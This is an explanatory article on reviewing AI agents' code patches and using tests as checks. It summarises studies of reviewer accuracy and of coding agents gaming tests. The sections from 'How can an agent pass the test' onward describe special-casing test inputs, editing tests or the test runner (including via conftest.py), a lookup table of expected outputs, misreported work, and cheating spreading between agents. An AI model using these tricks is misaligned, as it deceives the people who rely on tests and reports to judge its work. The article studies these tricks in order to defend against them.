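Here `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied. The line raises no error when that value is 1, even though it looks like a direct translation of the request, because Python treats 1 as equal to True and therefore as a member of `(True, False)`. On the ticket, a Django maintainer had suggested `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which is sound because it checks the value's type.

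The agent also wrote a test that supplied the number 1 and expected an error. That test should have failed on the agent's own patch, but it never ran. The agent's attempts to run it failed for unrelated reasons, including a testing tool that found no tests, and the agent finished anyway.

The researchers gave this patch to the smallest reviewer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with different kinds of evidence, and took five votes for each. Given only the request and the patch, Llama voted to accept all five times. When it was also given automatically compiled notes about possible problems, one of which mentioned that the comparison "can be surprising for 0/1", it voted to reject all five times. It did the same when told that the official test had failed. The notes led to the right verdict here, but across the whole set similar notes led Llama to reject about 75% of acceptable patches, while with the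 official test results it rejected none of them.

The official test may have been too strict, however. According to the discussion on Django's mailing list, a maintainer suspected that many people used 1 and 0, so the developers first added a warning and turned it into an error only in a later version. If the official test checks for the warning, it would fail a correct patch that raised the error requested in the ticket. GPT-5.4's patch was wrong either way, but the study labels patches by their official tests, so it may count some acceptable patches as defective.

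### Catch, over-rejection, coverage and risk

Groundability means whether an independent check can answer the question in dispute. Whether Django refuses the number 1 is groundable, because anyone can run the query with 1 and see what happens. A useful check must also not raise the same alarm on correct patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* lets a reviewer accept, reject or answer "uncertain", and uses four measures:

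- Catch is the share of defective patches that the reviewer rejects.
- Over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches that the reviewer rejects.
- Coverage is the share of all patches on which the reviewer makes a decision.
- Risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

The catch rate (the share of bad patches rejected) means little without the over-rejection rate (the share of good patches rejected), since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% on both. If the two rates are about equal, a rejection is no evidence that the patch is bad.

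### With the official test results

GPT-5.4 made 154 attempts at problems from SWE-bench, and 101 of the patches it submitted were defective. Of these, 76 left out something required, as in the Django example. The researchers developed their methods on 32 attempts and kept the other 122 for the final comparison. The table shows how the six reviewers did on those 122, first with the unchecked notes and then with the official test results.

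| Reviewer | Catch with notes (%) | Over-rejection with notes (%) | Catch with official results (%) | Over-rejection with official results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

With the notes, none of the six reviewers could reliably tell good patches from bad ones. With the official results, five improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Llama, the smallest, did far better with these results than any larger model did without them. This is the strongest evidence for the view that tests make an agent's work checkable, because only the evidence given to the reviewers changed.

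The near-perfect scores are partly circular, though, because the reviewers saw results from the same official tests that determined which patches counted as acceptable. A short program that read those results would have made no mistakes. The researchers therefore call the experiment an upper bound. It shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive check when given one, but not that anyone can produce such a check for new work.

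Some reviewers got cases wrong even with the answer available. Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected almost half of the acceptable patches. In a later audit of 198 of its mistaken rejections, 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Typically, the model quoted a line showing that the tests had passed, then concluded that they had failed. The researchers recommend that when a test result settles the matter, a program should apply it directly without asking a model to interpret it.

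In another experiment, closer to a reviewer's objection, they deleted one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. Llama caught 7% of these faults with the notes and all of them once the notes named the missing piece. GPT-4.1 went from 53% to 100%. So a correct objection in plain prose was enough to make even a weak reviewer reject the code. But false objections also persuaded these reviewers, as their over-rejection on real patches shows. A test could help by separating correct objections from false ones.

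### With generated tests

Real projects have no official tests for new work, so the researchers also built a system that does without them. It has four stages and stops at the first one that gives a verdict:

1. It rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error which a program can find without running the code, such as an undefined name.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the request and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. The system keeps the test only if it meets the fail-before check. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails.
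4. Llama reviews whatever is left, and may answer "uncertain".

On 121 of the held-out attempts (the researchers had lost access to one record), this system had 89% coverage, 33% risk, a 76% catch rate and a 66% over-rejection rate. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had 86% coverage, 26% risk, an 80% catch rate and a 67% over-rejection rate.

An over-rejection rate of 66% would make any gate unusable, but the tests caused little of it. The first three stages decided only 36 of the 121 cases. Llama decided the other 85 and accounted for 19 of the 21 wrongly rejected patches. The usual problem was that no usable test existed, so a weak reviewer had to decide without solid evidence.

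The system as a whole barely distinguished defective patches from acceptable ones. The published rates imply that, among the cases it decided, it rejected 68 of 83 defective patches (82%) and 21 of 25 acceptable ones (84%). Only 32 of the 121 patches were acceptable, so rejecting every patch would have been wrong 26% of the time, less often than the system was.

### What a pass or a failure should do to a reviewer's belief

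Rejecting a patch when a generated test failed on the patched code was right 82% of the time, while accepting a patch when a test passed was right only 30% of the time. The researchers conclude that a failure is strong evidence against a patch and a pass is weak evidence for one. That conclusion is sensible, but the percentages don't establish it, because most of the patches were defective to begin with.

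The published rates and totals imply these counts for the patches that had a usable test:

| | Acceptable patches | Defective patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failed | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Test passed | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 16 | 21 |

Before running any test, a reviewer should give a patch in this group a 24% chance of being acceptable (5 of 21). A failure lowers that chance to 18% and a pass raises it to 30%, so either result changes the reviewer's estimate by only about six percentage points.

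The starting point is the base rate, the share of patches that were acceptable regardless of test result. It was 26% for all 121 attempts, 24% for the 21 with a usable test, and about 30% excluding submissions that changed no code. A reviewer who started from 30% would conclude that they had learned nothing from a pass. The right comparison for these tests is 24%, but Gemini wrote usable tests for only some requests, and those requests may differ from the rest in other ways.

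Bayes' rule separates the effect of a test from the effect of the base rate. If $A$ means that the patch is acceptable and $D$ that it is defective, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(D \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid D)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that a patch is acceptable before the test, here 5 to 16. The second measures the strength of the evidence. In this sample, 3 of 5 acceptable patches and 7 of 16 defective ones passed, so a pass multiplied the odds by about 1.4. The other 2 of 5 and 9 of 16 failed, so a failure divided the odds by about 1.4. Both results were therefore about equally weak evidence.

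These numbers are very uncertain because only five patches were acceptable. If one of the two acceptable patches that failed had passed, 90% of the failing patches would have been unacceptable and 36% of the passing patches would have been acceptable.

With better tests, a failure should still be stronger evidence than a pass. Correct code will almost never fail a test that requires only what the reviewer asked for, but defective code will often pass it, because one test covers only a small part of what the code must do. Suppose such a test fails on 5% of acceptable patches and 60% of defective ones. The table compares this invented test with the tests in the study at three base rates.

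| Acceptable before the test (%) | After a failure, study's tests (%) | After a pass, study's tests (%) | After a failure, invented test (%) | After a pass, invented test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 30 | 3 | 43 |
| 50 | 42 | 58 | 8 | 70 |
| 80 | 74 | 85 | 25 | 90 |

If an agent's patches are usually bad, failing the invented test is nearly enough reason to reject one. But when most of an agent's patches are good, a quarter of the patches that fail are acceptable, so the reviewer should check the test before concluding that the code is wrong.

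Engineers at Meta confirmed only 8 of the 41 suspected faults that Becker and colleagues brought to them, probably in part because the vast majority of code changes cause no failures.

Other studies have also found that a patch that passes its tests is correct much more than 30% of the time. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which 229 first patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 176 by GPT-4o passed generated tests. Of the Claude patches, 78% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 67% of the GPT-4o patches. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B passed a test that it had chosen to run. Its patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when it had run the file or module that those tests belong to, and 60% of the time when it had run only other tests from the project or only a script of its own. Without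 the base rates of correct patches, we can't tell how much of the difference from 30% comes from better tests and how much from better patches.

A faithful test can give a reviewer strong evidence about whether the agent has dealt with the objection. The reviewer still needs to judge separately whether the whole change is fit to accept, because that also depends on faults that nobody has mentioned.

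### How a wrong patch passes

In one Django case from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, and the system accepted the patch. But the patch failed the official tests, which the generated test didn't predict because it checked only one of the behaviours the request required. In another Django case, the generated test required more than the request did, so both the agent's patch and the developers' own fix failed it.

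A test can also pass because something other than the requested behaviour satisfies its assertion. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a Django bug in which calling `flush`, a function that should send out any text still waiting in memory, did nothing. An agent using a Qwen model left `flush` as it was and changed `write` so that every piece of text went out immediately. The official test runs roughly like this:

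```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The last line checks only that a flush happened at some point. The agent's new `write` flushes on every call, so the test passes even though calling `flush` still has no effect. When Gao cleared the record after the first `write` and then called `flush`, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on output that can be written to but has no flush function, which the old code had handled.

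This test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, so it satisfies even c-CRAB's two-part rule. A reviewer who saw only the passing result would have no reason to suspect a problem, but one who read the patch might notice that `flush` hadn't changed.

### Reviewers that run their own tests

Current AI reviewers don't need to be given tests, because they can write their own. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches written by agents. The reviewers could read the project, run commands, and write tests. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong.

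Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches but seldom rejected correct ones. Opus 5.5 at medium effort, for example, rejected 53% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but for Opus nearly all the improvement came between low and medium.

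Shen and colleagues calculate how likely a patch is to be correct if Opus, reviewing at medium effort, accepts it. If one patch in six is wrong, about the rate they found among Django patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 83% of all patches are correct, compared with 91% of those Opus accepts. If half of the patches are wrong, 67% of those it accepts are correct. The same error rates imply that about 65% of its rejections would be right in the first case and 90% in the second.

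These results may understate how well the reviewers did. A model that classified the wrong patches rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the original request in only 6 of the 55 cases, and as not required in 32. Some of the acceptances that Shen and colleagues count as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

Running code helps less when the reviewer could have worked out most of what the results show by reading the code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six current models short Python and Java programs to review, each with a written requirement. For some reviews, the models also received the results of running the examples in the requirement. These results lowered the share of correct programs rejected from 16.0% to 14.4%. The share of faulty programs accepted was already below 1% and fell by half a percentage point.

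On correct programs, the results turned 96 rejections into acceptances, but also 57 acceptances into rejections. After Farrag corrected the labels of programs that turned out to be faulty, the reduction in wrong rejections was only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. A requirement's own examples are usually the cases its programmer had in mind, so they seldom settle a dispute about an unusual input. A test made from an objection can settle one if the reviewer has named the input that matters.

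### Easier to review or more correct?

A clear account of what the agent did may make its work easier for a reviewer to judge. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether asking for such an account in advance makes a difference. A delegation contract is a written brief that sets out the task, what the agent may change, the evidence it must return and the conditions for acceptance. It can name tests that the agent should run, but it is not itself a test contract.

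The study used ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines, such as fixing a date filter or adding missing tests. Two Claude models completed 64 runs. In some runs they received an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write, and in others they received a delegation contract. Four runs also required a fixed report template. Hidden checks tested the work, and three AI reviewers scored each result without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

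All 64 runs produced correct work, so the contracts couldn't have made the code more correct, but they did raise the reviewers' scores for sufficient evidence. Across 30 matched pairs of runs, the average score rose from 3.90 out of 5 with an ordinary request to 4.73 with a contract. Of the 90 paired reviewer scores behind that average, 62 were higher for the work done under a contract and 28 were tied.

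The contracts got agents to report things they otherwise rarely or never reported. Agents listed the files they had changed, with reasons, in 7% of ordinary runs and 93% of contract runs. They stated known limitations in none of the ordinary runs and 80% of the contract runs. They described the remaining risks in every run where the template required it and in no others. Contract runs used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

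None of this shows that a contract helps a reviewer reach the right decision. The share of reviews that accepted the work outright rose from 86% to 93%, but that could be due to chance. Every acceptance was correct because there was no bad work to reject, and a well-organised report might make a reviewer just as confident in a faulty patch. The reviewers were models from the same family as the agents, and a related model ran the study and drafted the paper. Schmalbach says the most important next step is to repeat the study with human reviewers.

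The notes in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* show that organised evidence is not necessarily reliable. On another set of 61 correct patches, three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 when they saw the notes, but 49, 61 and 61 when they saw official test results. Nobody had checked the warnings in the notes, just as nobody had checked the agent's account of its own work in the reports in Schmalbach's study.

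A report's accuracy also affects how easy the work is to review, even when the code is right. In one ordinary run, the agent said it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed and lowered their score for evidence, although the patch was correct.

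## How can an agent pass the test without meeting the objection?

A test result can be accurate while the reviewer's objection still stands. The keyboard test calls `check_keyboard_type([1])` and expects False, so an agent could pass it by adding two lines to the faulty function:

```python
def check_keyboard_type(keyboard):
    if keyboard == [1]:
        return False
    ...  # everything else stays as it was
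```

The function still crashes on `[2]`, which has exactly the fault the reviewer described. It also crashes on `[[]]`, a keyboard with one empty row, because it tries to read the first button of a row that has none.

### Overfitting, special-casing and tampering

The two added lines are special-casing, and the agent must have written them deliberately, because a branch for `[1]` alone doesn't happen by accident. An agent can also write a fix that is too narrow without meaning to cheat, such as one that checks only the first row. This is overfitting, which means that the code fits the examples in the test better than it fits the rule behind them. An agent that tampers leaves the function alone and changes the test, or the software that runs it, until the test passes.

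A second input, with the bad row further down, would probably have led the honest agent to the right fix. But an agent that special-cases test inputs can add a branch for each one it sees, and extra inputs don't help against an agent that can rewrite the test.

An agent's intent is often hard to determine from the outside. *Why do models task game* notes that when agents misreport their work, their written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." The misreport could be deception or just a habit of sounding finished. Across many models, the ones that game tasks more often are also more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist.

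*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives some idea of how common each behaviour is. The team trained an agent to repair real software and rewarded it when tests passed. An automated reviewer then checked the agent's commands, edits and test runs for behaviour that could lead to a pass without an honest repair.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Share of those attempts that passed (%) |
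|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Changing the software that runs the tests | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving the actual solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Changing what the tests expect | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |

The first column counts suspicious behaviour, not proven cheating. Attempts with overfitting or tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because agents tried these methods when stuck. Even so, the figures imply that about a quarter of all passes came from attempts that overfitted to the visible tests, and less than a tenth from attempts that tampered with the tests or the software around them. Retrieving the solution worked best, but it is seldom possible in live review, where nobody has written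 the fix yet. A team using test contracts can therefore expect overfitting more often than tampering.

### Longer programs, wider gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of a large program. They gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The measure is the gap

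$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests in that set that the program passes.

Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. Length predicts the gap only roughly ($R^2$ = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

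In the most blatant case, which involved a compiler, Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A team that has an agent produce several patches and keeps the one that passes the most tests in a test contract could make the same choice.

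Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which usually means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. That term is too broad here because combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent making an honest attempt would show a gap too. Adding combined features to the visible tests cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points.

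Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, but it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the compiler could pass the suite without cheating and still fail to reject invalid programs.

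A test contract resembles SpecBench's visible tests because each of its tests comes from one objection. In the online shop, one reviewer might object to negative prices and another to currency conversion. An agent could pass both tests and still charge a negative price on a foreign order. But most pull requests are much smaller than a compiler, so the gap should usually be smaller too.

### Tests that correct code can't pass

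Cheating is hard to count when some passes are honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by making the tests contradict the task. Some versions change one expected answer. For instance, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20, and the right count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other versions keep the original check and add a second one that contradicts it. The instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore means the agent broke the specification or changed the tests.

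They altered 103 programming-contest problems and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified in both ways. For the SWE-bench problems, they dropped any altered test that either the developers' fix or the unrepaired code passed.

Models from 2025 often cheated on the SWE-bench problems. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems when the tests contained one wrong answer. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the contest problems that had one wrong answer. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating, because models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench problems than on those of hard ones. Letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. A test contract gives an agent the same kind of feedback.

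The methods varied by developer. When given contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they special-cased inputs, changed how the program compares values, and made functions return different results on repeated calls as well.

Every pass in ImpossibleBench breaks the instructions, but an agent may not always realise it. One task was to make Django's MySQL code stop using outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when a user supplied both names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, an ordinary concern in software. An AI monitor accepted the explanation, but Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

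Newer models do not consistently cheat less than older ones. On the impossible contest problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work, from chess to protein design. Average cheating rates for current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In software engineering, where cheating meant searching for the existing fix, three agents never cheated and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68% of tasks. One of the three, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 72% across all ten kinds of work, so good behaviour on code may not carry over to other work. On matched tasks outside programming, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models because they found fewer of the opportunities and took fewer of those they found.

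Cheating can also make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate on it drops to a set level, such as 50%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for that model ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating attempts.

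### When a reviewer's test makes the task impossible

A test writer can accidentally write the kind of faulty test that Zhong and colleagues created on purpose. Suppose a test for the online shop requires a 20% discount on a price of 50 to give 30, when the right answer is 40. An agent can pass only by getting that price wrong or by tampering. Two reviewers' objections can also contradict each other. If one reviewer wants a 120% discount to give a price of 0, the other wants it to raise an error, and the team turns both objections into tests, an agent can't pass both without tampering.

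Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with review objections. Kusama and colleagues found that AI test writers working from bug reports sometimes produce tests that the developers' own fix fails. An agent could pass some of these tests by adding an unnecessary detail, which would do little harm. It could pass others, like the one for ripgrep's line numbers, only by making the program behave wrongly. Ghosh found an accidental case in an unaltered benchmark problem, where the visible test contradicted the problem's description and agents made their code fit the test.

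Instructions strongly affect what an agent does in this position. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was as high as 92% under loose instructions, but 1% when it was told to stop and report a flawed test. The loosest instructions asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which is roughly what a test contract requires.

If a team accepts code when the tests pass, an agent that fits its code to a wrong test isn't clearly cheating. Phan and colleagues object that contradictory tests can lead agents to make repairs that they openly disclose, and that such an obviously broken assignment leaves the agent unsure what its user wants. The instructions in ImpossibleBench gave the specification priority over the tests. A team that accepts code based on passing tests implies that the tests take priority, unless it also says what the agent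 should do when a test and the reviewer's words disagree.

When an agent games a bad test, the pass hides the problem with the test, whether or not gaming it counts as cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, problems that the agent never solved were much more likely to be badly specified than problems it solved regularly. A team whose agent keeps failing a test therefore has good reason to reread the test. If the agent games the test instead, the team sees a pass and has no such reason. The wrong test stays in the suite, the code gives a wrong answer, and anyone who later corrects the code will see the test fail.

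### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents facing a wrong test can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used contest problems from ImpossibleBench and about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every agent's instructions forbade special-casing and changing the tests, and required it to stop and explain if it could not finish the task as specified.

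When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it. This is a concern for turning objections into tests, because that sentence is the basic rule of a test contract.

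Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it there cheated. Copying of an accepted cheat did fall, from 96% to 68%, when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat partly because they take the acceptance as permission, and partly because the cheat shows them a way to pass a faulty test that no honest solution can pass.

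Marking the recorded cheat as accepted also made warnings less effective. When an honest teammate warned the others that the test was faulty, 20% cheated if the recorded cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the code carried a label. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

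Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Other Claude models were less resistant in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small open models until they tampered with the software that runs the tests, then gave those models' passing code to other agents as reference material for new problems. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. A low rate can mean that a model won't copy the method or that it can't. The tests in these experiments didn't contradict the task, so cheating can spread even where an honest solution exists.

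Examples of cheating can also reach an agent indirectly. Hu and colleagues found that tampering spread through shared memory and written plans as well as code. On hard problems, it sometimes continued down a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. In one such chain, the justifications accompanying the code became more persuasive further down the chain.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents proving mathematical theorems. One agent discovered how to get false proofs past the checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

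Agents that find a cheat may already have been looking for one. In one incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat.

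When many agents work under one test contract, the project's code can serve as their shared record. If one agent's special case passes and enters the main copy, later agents will find it there as accepted work. Ten agents passing a doubtful test independently would give a reviewer some reason to think the test is fair, but if nine of them had read the first agent's code, their passes would add very little evidence.

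## What keeps an agent from gaming the tests?

Tampering and special-casing need different protections. Tampering changes the tests, so a team can prevent it by controlling the test files. Special-casing changes only the code the agent is supposed to write, so the team has to detect it there or give the agent less reason to do it.

### Locking the tests and running them again

The simplest protection is to make the test files read-only. Zhong and colleagues tried this on their impossible SWE-bench tasks, undoing any edits to the tests before scoring. Agents could still use the tests for honest work, and the protection worked best against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It didn't stop agents from cheating in the program itself. In one Django task, GPT-5 made two contradictory assertions pass by creating an error code that counts as equal to any piece of text, a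 trick that works on any machine and requires no edits to the tests.

Most of the cheating that Ozer and Nti (2026) report in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* would have been possible even with the test file locked. They gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that matched the written specification and one that contradicted it. Five of the models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. In 440 of those runs the agent rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test, and in the other 27 it edited the test file. The instructions forbade editing the file, so the share of edits might be higher without that rule.

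A team can't lock every test file, because agents often have to write tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was proper because their task included writing new tests. The team only needs to lock the tests that are part of the test contract.

The team should also run those tests again somewhere the agent can't reach. In Ghosh's system, the host computer copies the agent's files after the agent's container has stopped, then checks the copy in fresh containers, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's claim that the tests passed. The team has to use its own copy of the tests and remove anything the agent added that changes how they run. For example, the Python tool pytest automatically loads any file named `conftest.py`, and code in that file can alter test results. Even a perfect re-run can't catch code that special-cases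 the tests, because that code does pass them.

### Varied inputs and mutants

An agent can fit its code to any fixed examples that it can read, as *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out, and the keyboard test has only one. A property-based test avoids fixed examples. As *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) explains, it has a generator, which produces many valid inputs, and a check that should succeed for all of them. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the keyboard objection might become:

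```python
good_rows = st.lists(st.just(["yes", "no"]))

@given(good_rows, st.integers(), good_rows)
def test_bad_row_anywhere(before, bad_row, after):
    keyboard = before + [bad_row] + after
    assert check_keyboard_type(keyboard) is False
```

Hypothesis runs this test many times, each time placing a number among a different set of valid rows. The agent can no longer pass by adding a branch for `[1]` or by checking only the first row. But it could still pass by rejecting only numbers, because the generator covers only the kinds of bad row that the test writer thought of. A row of `None`, Python's empty value, would then crash the function.

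*PBT-Bench* (2026) notes that good property-based tests are harder to write than ordinary ones, because the writer needs a rule that should hold for every input and a generator likely to produce inputs on which faulty code breaks that rule. Sometimes the rule can compare two results, so the writer doesn't have to work out the right answer. In the online shop, a larger discount should never raise the price, and the function that charges 10 for a 120% discount would fail a test of that rule.

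Mutants can show in advance which cheats a test would let through. The test writer could take the faulty keyboard function, add the branch for `[1]`, and run the original test on the result. The test would pass, which shows that it needs more inputs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) automates a similar search. It gives a language model a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asks it to write a wrong version that passes those tests but fails a larger hidden set.

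Mutants also help check a test writer's work. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) reports signs that coding agents loosen or drop assertions to get their own tests to pass. One agent's test missed a mutant that made a forbidden call, although the reference test caught it.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no fair test can catch them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists this among its unsolved limitations. A test writer who keeps tightening a test to catch such a mutant will end up rejecting good code. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore measures separately how often tests accept correct patches and how often they reject wrong ones, and finds that a test can be good at rejecting wrong patches and still be unreliable.

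### Visible and hidden tests in TDAD

An agent can't easily special-case a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

A common compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a system that does this. It turns a written specification into prompts that tell an AI agent how to behave, rather than into ordinary code. One of the paper's four specifications is for a customer service agent that must verify a customer's identity before changing an account.

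One model turns the specification into tests and may include an expectation only if a clause in the specification supports it. For each decision the agent must make, the main case becomes a visible test. The hidden tests reword the customer's message, use values exactly at a limit, or change one condition to see whether the response changes correctly. A second model then edits the prompt until every visible test passes, working in a container where the visible tests are read-only and the hidden tests are absent. Afterwards, a third model makes faulty copies of the finished prompt, such as one that skips the identity check, and the system runs the visible tests on them.

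Rehan measures the results with three fractions. The visible pass rate (VPR) and hidden pass rate (HPR) are

$$\text{VPR} = \frac{|\{t \in T_{\text{visible}} : t \text{ passes}\}|}{|T_{\text{visible}}|}, \qquad \text{HPR} = \frac{|\{t \in T_{\text{hidden}} : t \text{ passes}\}|}{|T_{\text{hidden}}|},$$

where $T_{\text{visible}}$ and $T_{\text{hidden}}$ are the two sets of tests. The mutation score (MS) is

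$$\text{MS} = \frac{|\{m \in M' : \text{some } t \in T_{\text{visible}} \text{ fails on } P_m\}|}{|M'|},$$

where $P_m$ is the prompt with fault $m$, and $M'$ contains only the faults that a separate check has shown to change the agent's behaviour.

Rehan ran the system three times on each specification, then three times on a revised version with new requirements. The rates below are averages over the runs that passed every visible test.

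| | Original specifications | Revised specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
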